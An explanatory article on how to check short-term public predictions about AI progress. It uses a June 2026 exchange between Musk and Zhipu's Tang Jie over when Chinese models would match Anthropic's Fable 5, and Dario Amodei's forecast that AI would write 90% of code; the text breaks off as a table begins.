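# How short-term public predictions about AI progress are checked

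## What these predictions are, and the June 2026 exchange about Chinese models

Short-term predictions about artificial intelligence are public statements that AI will reach some milestone within about two years. For example, someone may predict that AI will write most of a company's code, or that one country's models will match another's best. Company heads, researchers, investors and officials make these predictions in interviews and on social media, often in a few words. Anyone can check a prediction once its date has passed, provided they first decide what would count as it coming true.

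A June 2026 exchange on the social network X shows how much there is to settle when checking a prediction. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, had just released GLM-5.2. A few days earlier, the American company Anthropic had shut off Claude Fable 5, which many then regarded as the best model in the world, because of a US government order. On 18 June an X user asked Teortaxes, an independent researcher who blogs about AI development, when Chinese models would reach Fable's level. Teortaxes placed GLM-5.2 between two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and put the Chinese lag at about seven months once image understanding was included. A full Chinese equivalent of Fable would then arrive in November or December 2026. The fullest account of the exchange is *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”，马斯克“可能明年Q1”，智谱CEO唐杰“不需要那么久”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn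 in English).

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX and the AI company xAI, answered "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, replied that it "won't take that long". Tang named no date; the 2026 date comes from the headline of Shen (2026), *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*.

Musk then said that Chinese models might match Fable on benchmarks (standard tests) before the first quarter, but that matching it in real usefulness even by the first quarter would be impressive. He added that Anthropic had concentrated on usefulness, which barely shows in benchmark results but does show in revenue. Tang answered, as 윤 reported in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, that AI research in particular needs to concentrate on what intelligence really is. 윤 took this as an admission that Chinese companies are weak on revenue. The Chinese business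 site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *智谱市值突破万亿港元背后* (2026), found no disagreement, only a businessman and a scholar stressing different things. Both readings go further than Tang's words, which mention neither revenue nor a date.

So the exchange holds three forecasts about the same event, and one of the forecasters changed the yardstick halfway through.

### The vocabulary of the exchange

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. By default, it includes only publicly released models. Fable 5 was at the frontier in June 2026, and the dispute was over when a Chinese company would have a model as capable as Fable 5 was then.

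GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its roughly 750 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall such a model after release. Zhipu published it under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so customers send requests to Anthropic's service, which Anthropic can end, as it did with Fable 5.

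A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. On the harder SWE-Marathon, they scored 13.0 and 26.0. GLM-5.2 therefore looks level with Opus 4.8 or half as good, depending on the benchmark. Zhipu published its scores itself, and the market was wary of them until outside testers reported broadly similar results, according to *陸AI模型水準馬斯克按讚 認為與美國差距縮小* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

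A model's rank also depends on which models are counted. On Code Arena, users judge web pages made by competing models without knowing which model made each page. Shen put GLM-5.2 second in the world there, behind Fable 5, while 华尔街见闻 put it first among available models. Both can be right, since Fable 5 was unavailable that week.

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages chosen benchmarks with fixed weights, and its publisher occasionally revises it. GLM-5.2 raised Zhipu to third place among AI companies on this index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A composite index is less affected by the quirks of any single test, but it hides differences like the one between FrontierSWE and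 SWE-Marathon.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It matters for any catch-up forecast because learning from the leader's model is usually cheaper for a follower than developing the same abilities from scratch. But the follower must be able to query that model, so the leader's choice of whom to serve may affect how fast others catch up.

### Internal, restricted and public release

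At least three dates could count as the day Anthropic "had" a Fable-class model, because AI companies now release their strongest models in stages.

At first a model exists only inside the company. Teortaxes estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached its Preview state by early February 2026, two months before the company announced it. Outsiders can rarely confirm such dates, including for Chinese companies. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private.

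On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who would use it to secure important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, but so strong at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system. About 50 partners had access at the start. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

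On 9 June, Anthropic launched two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos 5 went to selected partners through Glasswing, while Fable 5 was open to paying customers generally and came with safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, called Fable 5 the first widespread release from the more powerful Mythos class. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

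Fable 5 was first available for three days. The US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos, and on 12 June Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Toyo Keizai's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* dates Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June and the release of its weights to 17 June, while 华尔街见闻 dates both to 15 June. The Miami Herald reported that Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, while Mythos stayed under tighter restrictions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so "Fable level" is ambiguous unless the speaker gives the version.

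These dates help explain the June disagreement, because two people who agree on how far behind Chinese models are could still give forecasts a quarter apart if they count from different dates. Teortaxes' seven months end in early September 2026 if counted from early February, in early November if counted from the restricted release on 7 April, and on 9 January 2027 if counted from the public release on 9 June. The last of these falls within Musk's quarter. Teortaxes' own window of November to December fits a count from April or May, although 华尔街见闻's summary of the reasoning mentions only February.

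### Estimates, dated forecasts and conditional forecasts

People often quote three sorts of statement side by side as "predictions", and each needs its own check.

One can test an estimate of the present straight away against models that already exist. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind at this point". He added that Chinese developers had not yet shown that they could invent something beyond the frontier. In June David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead official on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. On 9 July Musk said, "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Sacks's range could turn out too high or too low. Hassabis's estimate is harder to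 prove wrong, since both two months and eleven months would fit it.

A dated forecast states that something will happen by a certain time, and it is checked when that time is up. "Probably Q1" is a dated forecast with a rough probability attached. Tang's reply is a dated forecast only when read together with Musk's.

News reports turn the first sort into the second with surprising ease. Hassabis spoke of how far behind Chinese models were. The subheading of Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* has China potentially reaching the frontier within a few months, and 华尔街见闻 likewise presented his remark as a view about how soon Chinese models would catch up. The two claims differ a good deal. A runner who is six months behind reaches the leader's present position in six months if he keeps his pace, but by then the leader has moved on. Drawing level with the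 leader requires the follower to be faster. The June question was the easier one, about reaching a model that already existed. (How to calculate a lag, looking backward or forward, is a separate problem.)

A conditional forecast applies only while its condition holds. 华尔街见闻 published one in the same article, saying that developers were likely to use Chinese models even more while Anthropic's two models were offline. That condition ended for Fable 5 on 1 July, so usage after that date is little evidence of whether the forecast was sound. Many dated forecasts have an unstated condition. Teortaxes' window depends on the seven-month lag holding, and it is unclear whether that assumption covers a change in the supply of chips, which Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios was what China lacked. If an unstated condition fails, the forecast still counts as wrong, because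 the forecaster left the condition out. This may seem harsh, but without this rule any wrong forecast could be excused.

### Who listens, and what they decide

Governments have the most at stake. When GLM-5.2 appeared, the Trump administration was still debating how to let Anthropic release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI would sharply accelerate cyber threats within months. Restricting a model makes more sense if rivals are far behind. If an equivalent open-weight model is due in a few months, the restriction delays access to those capabilities only until then, and it harms the people it shuts out. One security researcher told Axios that limits on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to see what is coming.

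The argument for Anthropic's staged release depends almost entirely on the forecast. Willison argued for holding Mythos Preview back because defenders needed time before such abilities spread. How much time they have depends on the length of the lag, so a security team that plans for nine months and gets five will finish preparing too late.

Companies that buy AI services also use these predictions to decide whether to commit to an expensive American model or wait for a cheap open one. In June, they were also reminded that a supplier can suddenly become unavailable.

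Investors reacted first. Zhipu's shares, which the company had sold at HK$116.20 in January, touched HK$2,980 on 22 June and took its market value past HK$1 trillion, as *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reported that morning. Zhipu had taken in 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion, so buyers were paying for expected growth. Two days later the company was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale, helped, according to *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026), by the gap that Fable 5 had left. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) reported Tang's prediction alongside Bloomberg analysts' view that such comparisons with Anthropic "don't stand up to scrutiny" because Anthropic has far more money.

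虎嗅网 credited the rise in the share price to Musk's part in the exchange on X, mainly his praise of Anthropic's approach. The timing gives that only limited support. By Toyo Keizai's figures, the shares had already risen 33% on 15 June and another 42% over 17 and 18 June. The magazine attributed the rally to the model's release, its Code Arena ranking and Fable's suspension. Musk's remark may have added to the rise, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other news that week.

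Both speakers had money riding on the subject. Tang was talking about his own company's prospects. Musk's position is odder, because he competes with Anthropic and also supplies it. In September 2025 he had declared that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", a prediction he withdrew in July 2026, as Financial Express' *‘I was wrong about Anthropic’, Elon Musk hails Claude Fable* recounts. In between, in May, Anthropic had agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic provided some 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. None of this makes either forecast wrong. It is a reason to put little weight on how confident the two men sounded and to check the claims themselves, which takes five steps:

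1. Restate the remark as a claim with a definite subject, a threshold and a last date, and fix the resolution criterion (the rule that decides whether it came true) before looking at the result.
2. Choose a measurement that fits what the speaker meant.
3. Work out a baseline forecast, meaning what a simple rule such as the average past lag would have predicted.
4. Apply the criterion when the date arrives and give a verdict, which may be that the evidence cannot decide.
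5. Score the forecaster, together with as many of their other predictions as the record holds.

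## Restating a public remark as a claim that can be checked

Musk's "Probably Q1" is only two words, so a checker has to supply nearly everything else needed to test it. The first step is to record the exact words in the original language, the date, and the question that prompted them. Translation can change a forecast. For example, 华尔街见闻's headline translated "Probably" as 可能, which can also mean "possibly".

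Anything the speaker adds later, such as Musk's follow-up about usefulness, gets its own entry. If later remarks replaced the original, a forecaster could avoid being marked wrong by changing the claim before it was checked.

The checker then specifies who the claim is about (the subject), what has to happen (the event), how much of it is enough (the threshold), which tasks and settings count (the scope), the deadline, whose figures decide (the source), and how confident the speaker was (the probability). All of these except the probability make up the resolution criterion, which can greatly affect how likely a prediction seems. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a yearly forecasting contest, wrote that their estimates of the chance that an AI song would reach a top 20 ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the judging criteria.

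### The parts of a resolution criterion

Forecasting questions can define a "Chinese" company differently. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, counts a company as Chinese if it has a mainland headquarters, has at least half mainland ownership or control, or does most of its language-model work in mainland China. A company with its headquarters in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing would count under the third condition. The same company would not count on Polymarket, where people bet on events, because the rule in Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* excludes companies without a headquarters in China.

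The checker also has to name the model to be matched. Metaculus, another forecasting site, ran two questions about scores at the end of March 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between competing answers. The answer to *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025) was yes, and the answer to *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) was no. A prediction that China would "catch the Americans" by that date could have been judged right or wrong, depending on which company's models were used for comparison. For the June 2026 remarks, the model to match is Fable 5 as Anthropic launched it on 9 June, not the later 5.1 or 5.2.

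The claim should name an event that outsiders can date, so "publicly releases" is usually safer than "reaches". Predicted dates for similar-sounding events can also differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. It concludes that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement between AI forecasts, since people with the same definitions and the same data still disagree widely. Restating a remark carefully will therefore settle only the disagreements about wording.

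A claim that two models are "level" needs a threshold for how close they must be. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model on a major* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Fable 5 had 1507 points on the text version of Chatbot Arena, while the best openly released model, Zhipu's older GLM-5.1, had 1471. The scale works like chess ratings, and a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of the votes. Some users would already call the two models level, although about 25 others ranked between them.

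The scope of a claim includes the test's settings as well as its tasks. Chatbot Arena's style control option adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. Most of the betting rules about Chinese models require it to be off, but Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows a market that left it on, so this setting alone could decide who wins. In the June exchange, the obvious question of scope is whether to include image understanding. Teortaxes included it in the seven-month lag, but Musk and Tang did not mention it.

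Musk's "Q1" could mean that a matching model will arrive during those three months or by the end of them. If one arrived in late December 2026, the prediction would be wrong on the first reading and right on the second. Two Polymarket questions about Zhipu show how such wording can change the result. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Zai have a #1 AI model by December 31 2026* requires only that Zhipu hold first place at some time up to that date. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Zai have the best AI model at the end of December* counts only the table at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. A Zhipu model that led for one week in October and then fell back would meet the first condition but not the second.

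The rule should name the version of the index and the day on which the checker reads it, because an index can change while keeping its name. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring* (2025) opened in May 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 60 on the index. FutureSearch's mid-2026 figure for Fable 5 is also 60, but the equal scores don't mean the models are equally good, because the publisher revised the index in between. A rule that required only "a Chinese model with 60 on the Artificial Analysis index" would therefore have been met a year before Fable 5 existed. RAND's question named no version, and an administrator later voided it without giving a reason. The figures also moved within a single summer. GLM-5.2 had 51 points at its highest setting in FutureSearch's account, and 53 in the scores that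 Willison (2026) gave in August.

### "Probably", "may" and "will"

Speakers usually give their probability as a word, if they give one at all. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

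Kent responded with a scale in which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. People laughed at his plan for a fixed vocabulary and resisted it, and he gave up on getting it adopted. Official bodies have since drawn up their own scales, which differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares several of them. "Likely" means 66 to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO, so the panel would call an event with a 95% chance "likely", while NATO would use a stronger term.

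Readers' interpretations of probability words vary more than the scales' definitions do. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed the use of such words in intelligence work and found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about many other terms. Collins, in *How likely is “likely”?*, describes a later survey in which 90% of the answers for "likely" fell between 55% and 90%. For "real possibility", 90% of the answers fell between 20% and 80%, the same range that Kent had found among his colleagues.

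Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether an official scale linking words to probabilities helps readers understand what writers mean. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range was 5 to 20%, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. Readers who saw only the words averaged 32%. A link to the official table, or a note that appeared when the mouse was over the word, made little difference. Putting the numbers in brackets right after the word raised the average to 66%. Agreement was still incomplete, but a checker who translates a word into a number should print the two together.

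Kent's scale puts Musk's "Probably" at 75%, and 55 to 90% is a fair range for what he may have meant. His use of the word elsewhere could narrow that range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several surveys of the literature found that each person uses such words fairly consistently but that people differ widely from one another, although other researchers dispute that individuals are consistent. If Musk has elsewhere put a number on "probably", that number is better evidence of what he meant than Kent's scale.

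It also matters whether the 75% is the chance of arrival within one particular quarter or by a given date. The first reading leaves only 25% for all earlier and later dates combined, which would be a remarkably confident forecast for an offhand reply. The second, "75% by the end of March", is much more plausible.

If someone says that a Chinese model may match Fable 5 by March, the remark should be recorded as "not checkable", because it can't be proved wrong whether or not one does. Kent grouped "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps" under "possible", a word he wanted writers to keep for things whose odds they could not estimate. He pointed out that any of ten horses at the start of a race may win, however poor its chances.

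Much of Musk's follow-up falls into this class. He said Chinese models might match Fable on benchmarks before the first quarter, and that matching its usefulness even by then would be impressive. The second remark suggests he thought that unlikely, but he gave no odds for either. After the follow-up, it is hard to name an outcome that would have counted against him, which is a good reason to judge him on "Probably Q1".

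Tang's "won't take that long" has no hedge. Readers take "will" as stronger than "might". *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* describes an experiment by Kortenkamp and Moore on moral dilemmas, in which people judged a drastic act less acceptable when told its benefits "might" follow than when told they "will". But there was no clear evidence that everyone took "will" to mean 100%. A checker can read an unhedged "will" literally, as 100%, or as Kent's "almost certain", 93%, since people rarely mean more than that in conversation.

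Hedges also have social uses. Teigen notes that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that cautious words protect speakers from blame. Confident words make a speaker sound expert. A checker can score only the word used, though a company founder posting on X may have chosen it as much for these social reasons as to express an estimate of the odds.

### Four versions of "Fable 5's level"

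The phrase "Fable's level" came from the X user's question, and neither Musk nor Tang defined it. The four definitions below use different measures but the same deadline, and each applies to a publicly released model from a company headquartered in mainland China.

1. **The model ranks first on Code Arena.** This leaves out everything except front-end coding, meaning the part of a program that users see. Voters judge the look and behaviour of a page, and they may never notice poor code underneath. A Chinese model could also overtake Fable 5 and still rank second behind a newer American one.

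2. **The model scores at least as high as Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with both scores from the same version.** By FutureSearch's figures, GLM-5.2 was 9 points short in mid-2026. The index is much broader than Code Arena, but a fixed-weight average lets a strong result in one area make up for a weak one elsewhere. It also leaves out whatever its chosen benchmarks do not cover, and Artificial Analysis may retire the version before the deadline. The rule then needs a fallback, such as the newest version that includes both models.

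3. **Epoch AI's estimate for the model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is no lower than the bottom of the error interval around Fable 5's.** This allows for the fact that no score is exact. In exchange it accepts a model that is probably a little worse. The wording needs care: if overlap between the two models' intervals were enough, a model with few test results, and so a wide interval, would pass more easily than a thoroughly tested one. The ECI leaves out price, speed and any skill that the underlying benchmarks miss.

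4. **A government institute tests both models and finds the Chinese one no worse overall.** Sarma and colleagues name two bodies that do such testing, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies have less chance to train for tests that they cannot see. But an institute may test mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and it may never test both models or publish the comparison. The rule also has to specify whether the testers switch off Fable 5's safety classifiers. With them on, a refusal could look like a lack of skill.

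The Code Arena version is too narrow for what the X user asked. By 华尔街见闻's count of available models, GLM-5.2 also already ranked first there when the exchange took place, so that result is very unlikely to have been what Musk was forecasting for 2027. The two indices come closer to the general ability that "Fable's level" suggests. A government test would probably be the best evidence of the four, if it existed in time.

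None of these versions measures usefulness, which Musk brought up afterwards. A fifth version could have firms give both models the same paid work, without knowing which model is which, and count how much of the work they accept. No source regularly publishes such a comparison, so a checker who uses this version will probably end with "cannot decide".

### How forecasting platforms write the rule

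Forecasting sites have to settle these matters before anyone forecasts, so their rules are useful examples to follow. In 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese model would rank among the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. The rule specified the menu setting ("Overall"), the column to read and the ranks that would count, so anyone could repeat the check by reading one row of a table. On 23 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, and the question resolved as yes. The crowd's final forecast had been 30%.

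*Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, from State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, has a looser version. It requires a Chinese company to take first place on a major broad leaderboard, not just on a narrow subtask, and this can be checked. The lead must also survive routine updates, for an unstated length of time, and be strong enough to affect how practitioners see the field. These further conditions sensibly rule out a fluke, but they leave the publisher to judge its own prediction by deciding whether practitioners' views have changed enough.

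Nearly identical questions can have different rules for ties. Under Polymarket's rule for the end of 2026, a Chinese company's model must have a strictly higher score than all others, so a tie means no. In Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, a tie for the top score means yes. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* uses rank instead of score, and the model must be alone in first place or tied only with other Chinese models. Suppose a Zhipu model shares first rank with an American model that has a slightly higher score. Another Polymarket question, on whether Zhipu will be first "by" 31 December, would pay out because it accepts a tie on rank, but the other three would not.

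Leaderboards also change or disappear. In May 2025, Chatbot Arena's publisher rearranged its site while Good Judgment Open's question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of* was still open, and Good Judgment Open added a dated note naming the table it would use from then on. If the leaderboard disappears permanently, the market that Accrue lists uses "another credible source", while Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to no. The Polymarket rule is clearer but can give a wrong answer, since a model may be excellent even if the leaderboard is gone.

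Careful drafting does not prevent every dispute. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. The result was first yes, then changed to no after nine days and several disputes, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported. UMA, an outside system that settles contested markets, made the decision, and in May it had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. Traders put $242 million through the market, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then it was known what Zelenskyy had worn, and people were betting on what the word "suit" meant.

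In a smaller case, the wording of a rule and its intent supported different answers. On Kalshi, another betting site, people bet on whether the announcer of an American football game would say "turf". He said that a defender "turfs" the quarterback, and the market's odds on yes jumped from 25%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026). Those who bet on yes could argue that "turfs" contains "turf", while those who bet on no could argue that a verb for knocking someone down is a different word from the noun for a surface.

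The June 2026 claim could go wrong in the same way. If Fable 5 were offline on the day of the check, a Chinese model might rank first on a leaderboard of available models without having improved. The claim would then be literally true, but it wouldn't show whether Chinese models had caught up. A checker can guard against this by adding a sentence under the rule that states its intent, such as "the aim is to find out whether a Chinese model is as capable as Fable 5 was in June 2026", and by naming in advance who decides if the rule and the intent conflict.

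### Strict and charitable readings

Even after all this, an offhand remark will usually bear more than one fair restatement. The strict reading holds the speaker to the most demanding sense that the words support. The charitable reading takes the easiest sense that a listener could reasonably have understood at the time. For the June exchange they could look like this:

| Remark | Reading | What has to happen | When | Probability |
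|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, "Probably Q1" | Strict | A Chinese model matches Fable 5 on both indices and in a government institute's tests | For the first time between 1 January and 31 March 2027 | 75% |
| Musk, "Probably Q1" | Charitable | A Chinese model matches Fable 5 on either index | By 31 March 2027 | 75% |
| Tang, "won't take that long" | Strict | A Chinese model matches Fable 5 on both indices and in a government institute's tests | By 31 December 2026 | 100% |
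| Tang, "won't take that long" | Charitable | A Chinese model matches Fable 5 on either index | By 31 December 2026 | 93% |

A checker should report the verdict on both readings. If the verdicts agree, the remark's vagueness didn't affect the result. If they disagree, a checker who published only one would have decided the result by picking a definition. Checkers can be tempted to do this when the speaker is as widely admired and disliked as Musk. Applying the same two tests to Tang makes favouritism easier to spot.

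The two readings also test somewhat different things. If a Chinese model had matched Fable 5 on one index in December 2026, both men would be right on the charitable reading, which would hide their only disagreement, the timing. With Musk's narrower window, Tang would have been right about the timing and Musk's predicted date would have been too late.

Charitable readings need a limit, because when there are two verdicts, someone can always defend a forecaster by quoting the kinder one. A charitable reading may use any meaning the words had in June 2026, but it may not add a condition that the speaker left out or move a date. The strict reading also has a weakness here, because it depends on a government test that may never appear. Without that test, the strict verdict on both men would be "undecided", however good the Chinese models had become.

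## A worked case: the forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within months, and people have argued ever since about whether he was right. His forecast can illustrate every step of a check, unlike the June 2026 exchange, because Musk's deadline has not passed yet.

### The words and their deadlines

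The forecast appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), dated 10 March. The council's president, Mike Froman, asked Amodei where he stood in the debate about AI and jobs. Amodei said that in programming "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

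Three months from that day is 10 June 2025, six months is 10 September 2025, and twelve months is 10 March 2026. A checker should use the September date for the 90% claim, since his range extended to six months. He gave no probability for the forecast. Earlier in the talk he said he was 70 or 80% confident, but that was about AI reaching the level of Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, so the figure doesn't apply here.

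The twelve-month part of the forecast contains the word "may", so it is recorded as not checkable. People often drop that word when they repeat the remark, which turns it into a firm forecast that AI would write all code by March 2026.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure, and that their productivity would rise as long as tasks like these were left to them. His forecast was therefore about who writes the code, not about layoffs. In September 2025 he fairly complained that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

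### All code, or code at Anthropic

Most of the wording favours the broad reading. Amodei said "the code" without saying whose, described a "world", and never mentioned Anthropic's own code in his answer. The question was about employment in general, and a few sentences later he predicted that the same thing would happen in every industry.

The case for the narrow reading depends on the phrase "what we are finding", which he used to introduce the forecast. "We" could mean Anthropic, looking at its own engineers, or just as well people who build AI, looking at programming everywhere.

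A charitable reading shouldn't add conditions that the speaker left out, and limiting the claim to one company comes close to doing that. The narrower claim is still worth checking, because Amodei later defended the forecast on those terms and because Anthropic has published figures for itself, while nobody has them for the world. Anthropic is also about the easiest test of the forecast, since it makes the coding tool and uses it heavily, so if the forecast failed there, it almost certainly failed everywhere else.

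### The verdicts of September 2025

The first assessment came in early September, a few days before the six months were up. For The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025), Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the software customers use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence. The reporters also asked Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI. He would not have been surprised if AI wrote 90% of front-end code, at least as a first draft, but he put the share much lower for the back end, which users don't see.

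ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached the same conclusion after the deadline, using companies' own figures. Google had reported an AI share of more than 25% in late 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 or 30% of the code in the company's repositories. ITPro admitted that measuring the share across whole industries would be extremely hard. Some of its other evidence was irrelevant, such as a survey finding that 46% of developers distrust the accuracy of AI output, because people can distrust code and still use a great deal of it.

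A later study in the journal *Science*, described by Fortune (2026), is a better check on the broad reading. It examined Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States and less elsewhere. The study covers one language and one site, and the code was written some time before the article appeared. Even so, Amodei would be right only if the true share were about three times as high.

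### "Absolutely true", and Redwood's doubts

In October 2025, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei at the company's Dreamforce conference. Amodei said some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code. Amodei replied that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

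MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East soon dropped the qualification "many teams". Its article *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed this to "most teams" in the first sentence and didn't mention teams in the headline.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the claim later that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The analysis takes the narrow reading and counts mainly merged lines, which are lines a company has accepted into code that other staff may use or that may go to customers. It excludes code that models produce during their own training and probably excludes one-off scripts. It includes extra code that nobody would otherwise have written, if it is the sort of thing an employee might have written.

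By that count, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code across Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The overall share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if the count included every useful line, even those in one-off scripts.

Redwood Research had several reasons to doubt Amodei's claim. He had partly withdrawn it when Benioff pressed him. A month earlier he had said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and 70% would fall clearly short of the forecast. He also had an interest in being right, and Anthropic had published no precise figure. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish one, with a definition, in a formal document such as the safety report that accompanies a new model.

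The 50% figure is also an estimate, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees that outsiders can't check. One employee had told a conference that the figure was 90%, but Redwood Research thought that employee was wrong.

Redwood Research also tried to measure how wrong the forecast was. It interpreted Amodei's forecast as about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and expected this to take 9 to 15 months instead. It estimated that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit, meaning that it would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened.

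### How the count changes the percentage

Companies can count AI's share of code at several points. Suggested lines are everything the tool proposes, including what the programmer rejects. Committed lines are those a programmer saves to the project's history, perhaps in a private copy. Merged lines are those added to the shared code, usually after review. The earlier a company counts, the more discarded AI output its figure includes.

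The share also depends on whether the company counts new code or all the code it has. Nadella spoke of code "inside of our repos", and a repository may hold decades of code written before these tools existed. AI could write every new line at such a company for a year and still account for a small part of the total.

When AI drafts a line and a person changes it, a company can credit the tool, the person or both with writing it. If a line is called "AI-assisted", the tool may have done very little.

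Suppose a small team merges 1,000 new lines of code in a week. People typed 400 of them. AI drafted the other 600, and people rewrote 200 of those before merging. That week AI also wrote 3,000 lines of scripts that the team ran once and deleted.

| What the team counts | AI's lines | All lines | AI's share |
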